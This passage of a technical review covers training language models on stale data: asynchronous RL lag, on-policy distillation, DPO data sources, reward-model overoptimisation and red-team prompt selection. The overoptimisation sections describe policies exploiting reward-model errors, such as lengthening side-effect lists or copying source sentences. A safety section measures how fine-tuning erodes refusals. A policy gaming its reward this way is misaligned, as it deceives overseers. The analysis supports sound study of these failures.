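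They then compared PPO with other losses. PPO did best on fresh responses but lost much of its advantage as N rose, as did RLOO, a simpler relative. Online DPO, which samples two responses from the model, has the reward model rank them, and applies the DPO loss to the pair, worsened least. At N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses worsened more, so the contrast between the two responses probably matters more than having two to choose from. These results don't show that ordinary DPO works on A's pairs, because even at N = 64 the oldest responses came from 63 updates earlier in the same run.

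Larger policies tolerated more lag. As model size increased from 410 million to 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, results for different amounts of lag moved closer together. Increasing the size of the reward model did not have this effect. Training with a lag of one update matched the performance of synchronous training and was about 25% faster for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 40% faster and reached the same final performance.

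Zheng, Zhao and Chen tested much older responses on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The system stored every batch of answers and trained on it once, k updates later. Each step contained four updates, so "fresh" answers were 0 to 3 updates old and the stalest were 256 to 259 updates old. Their new method, M2PO, trained only on the stalest answers. The figures are average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

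| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, lag 256 | M2PO, lag 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

GRPO lost between 2.6 and 10.6 points. Among the Qwen3 models, the one with 1.7 billion parameters lost the least and the one with 4 billion lost the most, so the tolerance that Noukhovitch and colleagues found in larger policies does not appear here.

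To find the cause, the researchers removed clipping, GRPO's main safeguard. GRPO divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it, and clipping ignores updates that would push this ratio further outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. Without clipping, training on the stalest answers at first did much better than ordinary GRPO, sometimes as well as training on fresh answers, but then collapsed. The old answers still contained enough information to learn from, but clipping was discarding too much of it. In an analysis of 90 million tokens, the ratio was furthest from 1 where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. Commonly clipped words included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a step of reasoning.

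M2PO clips more selectively. For a token whose probability ratio is r, it computes (log r)². Among the tokens that clipping could affect, it removes those with the largest values, one at a time, until the average is 0.04 or less. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling out. If one token has become twice as likely and another half as likely, their log-ratios average zero, but the squares average 0.48. On the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO excluded 0.06% of tokens over the whole run, compared with 1.22% for GRPO at the same lag.

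The table compares M2PO on responses 256 updates old with a different algorithm on fresh ones, so it doesn't show whether M2PO would do better with fresh responses. The researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks, which can hide a later decline. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) found that at a lag of only 32 updates, M2PO peaked early and then got worse on every benchmark, for models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Its final scores still beat GRPO's, by 8.1 and 3.0 points. This finding comes from a team with a rival method. Their method raises each importance weight to a power below 1 when a few responses would otherwise dominate, and it scored about two points more than the next best.

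The lag a run tolerates also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had the generating model copy the trained model's weights every S updates and looked for the highest stable learning rate. For Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the product of S and that rate was roughly constant, so doubling the interval roughly halved the highest stable rate. A lower rate may also only delay collapse. Among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so if the reward rises for twice as long after a developer halves the rate, the run may still be unstable.

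*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces training collapse to poorly scored responses containing tokens that are already much less probable under the current model than under the old one. The destabilising updates come from the part of the response after such a token. Apart from these updates, old responses still contain a usable signal. *BAPO* (2025) reports that older data makes a model's outputs lose variety faster, which reduces exploration. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a precaution used in production training, a loss that caps the importance weight but lets it fall to zero, so a token that has become improbable has little influence.

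Reusing old responses can save enough generation to justify some trouble. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters partly on old responses. They performed comparably to leading models of their size with 30 to 450 times fewer generated responses. When the data was severely off-policy, though, the models stopped checking their own reasoning.

### Freshness in on-policy distillation

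Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. The student's responses also go stale, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how quickly.

*f-OPD* (Chen, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared lags of 0, 2, 4 and 8 updates on mathematics, mathematics with a code interpreter, and fixing bugs in real software. Performance fell steadily as lag increased on all three tasks, and most on bug fixing, where a lag of 8 reduced it by roughly 40%. In the main comparison on that task, an 8-billion-parameter student solved 41.8% of problems with synchronous training and 26.8% with asynchronous training, and three of five asynchronous runs collapsed.

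A lag of 8 did more harm here than a lag of 256 did to GRPO in the mathematics experiments. The algorithms differ, but the researchers also cite the length of the task as a factor. In software repair, each action changes what the model sees next, so a small difference between the old and current student can lead to a situation the current student would never have reached. The teacher's information can also go stale if the teacher scored a response in a context that has since changed.

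Chen and colleagues therefore give every stored response a freshness score,

f = (1 / (τ + 1)) · exp( −α√D_roll − β√D_sup ),

where τ is the lag in updates. D_roll is the KL divergence between the current student and the one that wrote the response, D_sup is the divergence between the teacher's predictions in the current and the original context, and α and β set how much each counts. Responses with low scores count for less or drop out, and the system generates a new batch when the average falls too far. With these controls the student solved 39.4% of the software problems, and training ran 1.46 times as fast as the synchronous version. Weighting by lag alone brought it only to 34.9%, which suggests that responses of the same age can differ a good deal in how stale they are.

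Lag has the advantage of requiring no extra computation. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) rejects any response more than six updates old and describes lag as an easily computed proxy for drift.

The choice of loss also affects how much lag training tolerates, as it did for preference training. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student using two versions of the KL divergence. Forward KL weights each possible next token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Reverse KL gave better accuracy on fresh responses, but its accuracy declined faster and fell behind forward KL's as the lag grew. One likely reason is that systems usually save the teacher's scores for only a few tokens at each position, chosen when the old student wrote the response, so the current student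 may favour a token that the teacher never scored. Recomputing the student's side of the comparison at training time helped reverse KL most, and M2PO brought no consistent further gain.

Old responses can even be useful because of their mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that mixes the current student's responses with those of a fixed, weaker model. The weaker model makes mistakes that the student currently doesn't, and the teacher shows how to recover from them.

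### Pairs written by a different model

The model that wrote the responses and the model trained on them may be many thousands of updates apart, or share no training at all. Experiments in these cases usually compare preference pairs from the model being trained with pairs from another model, rather than counting updates. Some researchers use "on-policy" loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), for example, includes pairs from a recent checkpoint, which may be a full round of training old by the time the model has learned from them.

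Wang and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt from the model in training and five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. A reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst from each source became a pair. Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with only some imitation training, had a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, after DPO on the larger model's pairs than after DPO on its own. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which their developers had already trained extensively as assistants, the models' own responses worked better.

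*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split and then followed it over two rounds of training. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many models, and the same preference model labelled both kinds of data. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. Both second-round columns start from the model trained on static pairs:

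| Model | Start | Round 1, static pairs | Round 1, own responses | Round 2, static pairs | Round 2, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses than from static pairs, while Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses in both rounds. In the first round, static pairs helped Zephyr more than twice as much as its own responses did. After that round of static pairs, its own responses added 9.5 points more than a second round of static pairs. When Zephyr started with its own responses instead, static pairs still worked better in the second round, adding 8.5 points. So the earlier training on static pairs made fresh responses worthwhile for Zephyr.

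Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model has yet to learn what people like and benefits from varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits from high-quality ones. They propose identifying the stage by estimating whether the model's responses or the static ones lie closer to the text that people prefer. This measurement is separate from testing which data works better, so the explanation isn't circular, and a developer could take it before choosing its data.

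### Quality, diversity and distance

These experiments change several things at once, because switching to a different model's responses may change their quality, their variety, and how close they are to what the current model would write.

*InCo-DPO* comes nearest to separating the effect of a response's quality from that of its distance from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues measured distance with a consistency weight, which averages the probabilities that the model gives to a response's tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusted for how certain the model is at each position. The weight is usually above 0.9 for a model's own responses and below 0.6 for another model's. They then had the large model write the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of each response and the model in training write the rest. The reward model scored these hybrids well above the smaller model's unaided responses,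 and their consistency was only slightly lower. For Llama-3 and Gemma-2, DPO on pairs of hybrids worked better than DPO on responses written entirely by either the large model or the model in training. Higher-quality responses therefore help even an instruction-tuned model if they stay close to what it would write.

*CroCo* (2026) concludes the opposite, that the benefit comes from the responses being on-policy (written by the model being trained) rather than from their quality. It trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on responses from aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. EuroLLM improved by at most 1.7 points over its starting point, and often not at all, but improved much more when trained on its own responses. However, aya is the smaller model, and its responses may also have been worse, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of origin from that of quality.

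Diversity has the least direct evidence. UltraFeedback's variety may explain why its pairs helped Zephyr at first, but the responses in those pairs also differ from Zephyr's in quality. Version-lag experiments control for more, since every response comes from a version of the same model. But older versions have had less training and are usually weaker, so some of the harm that researchers attribute to lag may come from lower-quality responses.

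The encouraging results are a poor guide for the developer with A's pairs. Mistral-Base learned from a model ten times its size, and Zephyr learned from a mixture of many models. A's pairs come from a single model that is probably weaker than B, and B has presumably been thoroughly trained as an assistant, like Llama-3. The closest match is the translation experiment, where DPO brought no improvement and only a purpose-built loss recovered the useful part. If B still has a fault that A's annotators corrected, pairs about that fault may be worth keeping even if the rest are not.

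### Safety that fades after further training

All of these comparisons test a model right after training. Developers and their customers often fine-tune it later, and a difference between training on old and fresh responses may show up only then.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this with a teacher called SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety material into its original training text. The researchers distilled its safety into an ordinary model of the same size. In the off-policy version the student learned from responses that the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied the probabilities for each next token. All the students also had ordinary safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety,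 and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with, on four benchmarks:

| Model | Before the mathematics | After |
|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student taught off-policy by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student taught on-policy by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student taught on-policy by an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |
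| SafeLM itself, after safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Before the mathematics training, the off-policy student looked almost as safe as the on-policy student and safer than the student with ordinary training alone. Afterwards, it was about ten points less safe than the on-policy student, which SafeLM had also taught, and slightly less safe than the student that SafeLM had never taught. The student that learned from fresh responses with an ordinary teacher also lost its safety, so fresh responses alone were not enough.

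Shang and colleagues attribute the gap to whose responses the student learns from. A safe teacher's responses rarely contain the beginnings of a harmful answer, so a student that only reads them gets little practice at abandoning one it has started. To test this, they took harmful text that the original student had begun to write and measured how likely each trained student was to continue it with particular harmful words. On-policy teaching reduced those probabilities far more than off-policy teaching did.

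The two versions of distillation also used different losses, forward KL for the teacher's responses and reverse KL for the student's, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference. The experiments used only one teacher of this kind. On-policy teaching still helped larger Llama students, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics was close to 12%, compared with 19% and 17% for ordinary safety training. When at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the on-policy student was no safer than one with ordinary safety training.

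A teacher model, not a predecessor, wrote the off-policy responses in this experiment, but training B on A's safe replies would have much the same effect. Those replies show B how A avoided unsafe behavior, and they rarely start from the mistakes that B makes. A developer that trains B on them would need to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning it on harmless data, because the test before fine-tuning gave no warning in this experiment.

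## Reward models fitted to an earlier model's responses

A developer can also use A's preference pairs to fit a reward model, which then scores the responses that B writes during training. Because the reward model learned only from A's responses, it may rank A's responses accurately but B's poorly. Training makes this worse, because B learns to write whatever the reward model overrates.

### A feature that never varied

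Suppose people care about two features of an answer to the painkiller question: whether it gives a clear warning (c, which is 1 or 0) and how many side effects it lists (s). Their true score for an answer is

r = 2c − 0.5s,

so they want the warning and dislike long lists. A never lists side effects, so s is zero in all 50,000 pairs. The reward model has the right form, w₁c + w₂s, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. In every pair from A that difference is w₁ times the difference in c. Training therefore finds w₁ = 2 and leaves w₂ at its starting value, which happens to be 0.3.

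On fresh pairs from A, this reward model would pass any test. Now let B write two replies that both contain the warning, one with two side effects and one with six. The reward model gives them 2.6 and 3.8. People would give them 1 and −1. If B trains against these scores, its average reply might change like this:

| | Replies with a clear warning | Side effects listed | Reward model's score | People's score |
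|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Early in training | 90% | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Later in training | 100% | 8 | 4.4 | −2.0 |

Model B improves at first because the reward model correctly rewards including the warning. Once every reply includes the warning, only a longer list can raise the score.

A starting value of −0.3 for w₂ would have done no harm, because B would have shortened its lists. But real responses have many features that A never varied. Some of those features will have weights that are too high by chance, and optimisation will push B towards them. More pairs from A would not help, because even five million would leave w₂ at 0.3. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy depends only on how far B moves, so it restrains good and bad changes alike.

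### How far old comparisons can take a policy

Researchers call the later stage of this process overoptimisation. Tracking it with human judges would require new judgements throughout training, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled the pairs used to train a proxy reward model, and the researchers recorded both models' scores as they optimised a policy against the proxy. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell. Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

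The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why reward models become less reliable late in training. The reward model was fitted to the initial language model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it is poorly calibrated for the better responses that the language model later learns to produce.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) directly measured how a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes. They fitted a reward model to 50,000 comparisons and kept it fixed while a policy trained on its judgements. At intervals they took pairs of responses from the current policy and checked how often the reward model agreed with the true reward, which they knew because they had defined the tasks. On most tasks agreement fell as training went on, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than chance. The falls were largest when the policy had to use as many words as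 possible from a list of 30 in a short text, and when it had to solve arithmetic expressions step by step. The policies were small (125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for the arithmetic) and the rewards artificial, so a chat model's reward model may lose accuracy more slowly.

How much a larger set of old comparisons would help is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons when the policy may move at most K nats from its reference:

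gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. With the hypothetical developer's 50,000 pairs, the logarithm is 11.5 nats even if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 6.9 nats if one in a hundred responses is relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many pairs would raise the first figure to 13.8 nats, but would raise the limit on the gain by only about 10%.

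The proof treats the quality of each response as independent of all the others, so judging one gives no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalise, but the shape of the law still closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons (R² of 97% to 99%), using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proof also assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about which responses were good, which is not true of pairs sampled from a policy that has already learned from earlier judgements. The limit therefore applies to collecting more of A's pairs, and a developer that collects new pairs as the policy improves may exceed it.

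### How often developers have collected new comparisons

In an early example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human choices among four responses (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). In the online version, labellers kept judging samples from the current policy. The researchers fitted the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it, each time starting afresh on all the labels so far. In the offline version, labellers judged only the original model's samples.

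The two versions did equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, preferences split 50–50 on cheerfulness and 48–52 on description. With 60,000 labels each, people preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table.) The researchers suggest that the style tasks need very little data. They also held the style policies to a divergence of 6 or 10 nats, which may have kept the original labels relevant.

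The advantage for summaries is less certain than it looks. In the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 online labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so chance differences between training runs must be large, and they could also affect the comparison of online with offline labels.

The online models, which were trained on fresh labels, also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the copies to summaries written by people, probably because a copied sentence is quick to check. Continuous collection made it harder to control the labellers' quality, and the team failed to catch the problem. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model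 frozen, then sample from the new policy and start again.

Later projects mostly followed this advice. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes updating its preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Anthropic trained a new model each round instead of continuing with the last one, and crowdworkers talked to several snapshots from different stages of training. They clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained without the online data. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds with agents that built towers on request. The project started from 55,000 episodes and added the new feedback to the old before refitting.

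Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches. As the chat model improved, annotators rated more and more pairs as nearly equal, so newer comparisons were more relevant but harder to judge. For Llama 3, Meta collected new annotations in each of six rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. Meta evidently expected old pairs to stay useful for longer in a reward model. That is plausible, since an old pair is still a correct example of a better and a worse response, even if the new policy would write neither.

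Academic work from 2025 and 2026 uses shorter cycles because it doesn't need human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model once for every two policy updates, where each update is a full epoch of training. *CAFE* (2026) trains one 7-billion-parameter model as both a search agent and its critic. It runs five cycles, each with 100 steps of reinforcement learning and one round of training on preference pairs taken from the agent's own attempts. The whole process takes about two days, so a feedback update comes roughly every ten hours.

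### Reweighting the old comparisons

If new judgements are unavailable, a developer can try to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from an argument that the standard method would fail even with unlimited data. Let L_A(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by A, and L_B(θ) the same for pairs written by B. As A's dataset grows, fitting approaches the parameters θ° that minimise L_A. Training B calls for the parameters θ* that minimise L_B. By definition,

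L_B(θ°) ≥ L_B(θ*),

and in general the two sides are equal only while B still writes exactly as A did. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent when more data does not bring it to the right value, and here θ° is an inconsistent estimate of θ*.

The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match people's preferences exactly. Suppose people value a list of s side effects at s − 0.1s², which is highest at s = 5, and the reward model can fit only a straight line. If A's lists have 0 to 3 items and B's have 6 to 10, the best-fitting line rises by about 0.7 per item on A's lists and falls by about 0.6 per item on B's. A reward model that could represent the curve would not have this problem if it had enough data and A produced at least a few lists of every length.

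Their remedy is to fit the reward model again on the old pairs, with more weight on those that the current policy is likelier to write. The weight of a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is

π_B(y_w) π_B(y_l) / [ π_A(y_w) π_A(y_l) ].

The annotator's judgement cancels out of the weights because it depends only on the two responses. With these weights, A's pairs give the correct average loss for B, and the fit approaches θ* as the dataset grows. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight. No weighting can help if the 50,000 stored pairs happen to contain no lists.

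Refitting after every policy update would take far too long, so Ackermann and colleagues refit after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, on the grounds that the new reward model is accurate there. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and also judged the results. The figures are the share of responses it preferred to reference answers:

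| Policy and task | Reward model never refitted | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

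Only the first row averages several runs. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, starts from a weak baseline, as DPO reached 64.8% on the same data. But the improvement does not depend on the gold model, since two refits also raised Pythia 1B from 57.0% to 70.4% with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge.

Much of the gain comes from moving the reference point. In a separate single run, plain PPO scored 59.6% and the full method scored 71.7%. Moving PPO's reference point without refitting the reward model raised the score to 67.5%, which achieved about two-thirds of the full method's improvement.

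The weights can't have contributed much. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the researchers capped the ratio at ten and raised it to the power 0.001. A pair therefore gets a weight of 1.002 if the current policy is a million times more likely to write it, and 0.986 if the policy is a million times less likely to. They report no ablation that refits the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining four points could come from the extra fitting.

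Refitting more often than every 100,000 samples made the results worse. Intervals of 50,000 and 25,000 gave lower gold scores, and 10,000 gave much lower ones. This is probably because each refit also resets PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward, and its predictions are poor for roughly the next 20,000 samples. The finding is therefore a reason to let PPO settle after a refit, but it doesn't show that the reward model stays accurate for 100,000 samples. More refits at the 100,000-sample interval helped a little, with 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four.

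### New labels and self-made labels

Fresh labels can correct errors that reweighting can't, such as the wrong weight on side effects in the first example. D2PO uses few of them. The policy writes pairs of responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO. At intervals, the true preference source labels a small batch of the current policy's pairs, usually those with the closest reward model scores. The reward model trains on these labels, then labels the next, much larger batch.

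On the artificial tasks, the reward model stayed accurate under this scheme and sometimes became more accurate during training. Singhal and colleagues used 2,600 to 5,600 true labels, including 1,600 collected before training. Policies trained with labels collected during training reached higher rewards than policies trained with 50,000 labels collected in advance. On the word-list task, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to match what DPO achieved with 300 using true labels alone.

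The advantage was less clear in arithmetic. In a more realistic chat setting, where a strong public reward model supplied the true preferences, updating improved accuracy early in training, but by less than on the artificial tasks. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern. Using the policy as its own judge failed on two of the four artificial tasks and did poorly on a third, so a separate reward model that learns only from true labels has some value.

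Mutual-Taught updates the reward model without new judgements. After each stage of policy training, it pairs a response from the policy before that stage with one from the policy after it, and labels the later one as better. It drops pairs where the old reward model scores the earlier response much higher, adds first-stage pairs labelled by the original reward model, and refits the reward model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the reward model's average on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while ordinary chat slipped from 99.4 to 98.2. When the original and updated reward models each picked the best of several responses from the trained policy, GPT-4 preferred the updated model's choice 67.3% of the time and the original's 12.2%. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval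 2 was 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model.

The method assumes that training made the policy better, but with overoptimisation it may not have. If B has learned to list eight side effects where it used to list two, Mutual-Taught will label the longer lists as better and train the reward model to make the same mistake again. Shi and colleagues choose the best checkpoint from each stage before making the pairs, but they use the old reward model to choose it. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on summaries with Pythia 1B, an earlier method that also labels the policy's new responses automatically averaged 57.1%, below the 62.9% for a reward model left unchanged, and its results varied widely from run to run.

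### Models that compare two responses

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first, instead of scoring each response separately. The method looks for a policy whose responses, according to this model, people would on average prefer to those of any other policy. The paper argues that a preference model is "essentially invariant" to which policy generated its training responses, whereas a reward model is not. If so, a developer could keep the preference model from one round to the next and just add new pairs.

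The argument holds in the ideal case. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern of preferences, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, and that share doesn't depend on how often A wrote either one. But a reward model has to fit all the comparisons by giving each response a single score. When no set of scores can match people's preferences, the best fit depends on which pairs are common in the data.

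Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, and two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If the earlier model writes Y 80% of the time and the others 10% each, comparisons of X with Z are rare, and the best-fitting scores are about 0.48 for X, 0 for Y and −0.48 for Z. The reward model then predicts that 72% of people prefer X to Z, but only 33% do. If the data instead comes from a model that writes Z 80% of the time, a reward model fitted to the same people's judgements ranks Y first and X last. A preference model would get all three pairs right in both cases.

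This advantage exists only when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they do fit, a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data would also recover the right scores from any source that has some chance of producing each possible response.

The ideal case also covers only responses that appear in the data, which is a serious restriction when the dataset is finite. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model learned from such a dataset may still depend on the source of the responses, because it is most accurate where it has the most examples. In the painkiller example, A's pairs contain no lists, so a preference model trained on them has no basis for choosing between a list of two side effects and a list of six. The reward model has the same problem.

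A pairwise model may depend less on how often A wrote each response, but it can't supply judgements of responses that A never wrote. Munos and colleagues say they generally expect this lower dependence. Their experiments compare ways of training the policy to write summaries, and they say the results are not meant to show that the approach beats ordinary reward models.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

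A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so it inherits something from the model it was built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 100 reward models on a new benchmark, in which most questions require picking the one good response out of four, and then used some of these models to train policies with PPO. Benchmark scores were a helpful signal for PPO, but choosing the highest scorer did not guarantee a good policy. When the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, the trained policy could be significantly worse, even if the reward model had a high score.

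The scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Best-of-N sampling is probably less demanding of a reward model than PPO, which keeps pushing the policy towards the reward model's errors. The benchmark's responses also come from 20 models or from people, so a good score doesn't show that a reward model is accurate on one particular policy's responses late in training. An earlier comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

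Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatched reward model can still be useful. They used their Llama-based reward models to label responses for Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, and trained it with DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.4% to 42.0% with the original reward model and to 46.8% with the updated one, although the update had used only Llama's responses. They did not try a reward model built on Mistral, so a matched one might have worked even better. DPO on labelled pairs may also tolerate a mismatch better than PPO, because it uses only which of the two responses scored higher.

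If B comes from a new lineage, the old reward model is mismatched in its weights as well as fitted to the wrong responses. The developer can correct the lineage mismatch without collecting new judgements, by building a new reward model on B and fitting it to the same 50,000 pairs from A. The new reward model would still have no training on lists of side effects.

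## Red-team prompts collected against earlier models

The developer's 5,000 red-team prompts go stale because they are tied to A's particular weaknesses. Testers kept each prompt because it worked on A. The prompts contain none of A's responses, so B can't learn A's habits from them.

### Prompts chosen because A failed

Suppose the testers wrote 50,000 prompts, tried them all on A, and kept the 5,000 that produced a forbidden answer. The developer later finds the other 45,000 and runs everything on B:

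| | B gives a forbidden answer | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gave a forbidden answer (kept) | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| A refused (discarded) | 4,500 | 40,500 | 45,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

The two models fail equally often over all 50,000 prompts, but on the stored prompts A's attack success rate is 100% and B's is 10%, which makes B look ten times as safe. Running both models on the same prompts rules out a difference in difficulty, but it can't correct for how the testers chose the prompts. The stored set also misses 4,500 of the 5,000 prompts that work on B.

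In this table, A's failures don't help predict B's, so B's failure rate is the same on the stored prompts as on all of them. Related models probably share some weaknesses. If 2,500 of the stored prompts worked on B and its total stayed at 5,000 failures, the stored set would contain half of B's failures, but the rate measured on it would be 50%, five times too high. If the developer had trained B to refuse the stored prompts, the measured rate would be too low.

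Chance exaggerates the contrast further. Chat models usually sample their answers, so a prompt that worked once on A may fail the next time. If every stored prompt works half the time, A's rate will fall from 100% to about 50% when the developer runs the set again. The developer should therefore compare B's result with a new run of A. The same applies to any test made from an earlier model's failures, such as the conversations OpenAI picks because its existing models handled them badly.

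### Older datasets built with a model in the loop

Researchers ran into this selection effect before chat assistants were common. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is correct, incorrect or neither. Crowdworkers wrote statements and saw the model's answers as they went, trying to make it go wrong. The test sets contain only statements that the model got wrong and other people confirmed. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted successive versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model. The figures are accuracy, where guessing would give 33%:

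| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against a later RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, the round 1 target | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT, also trained on round 1 data | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa, with the first BERT's training data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, the round 2 target | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

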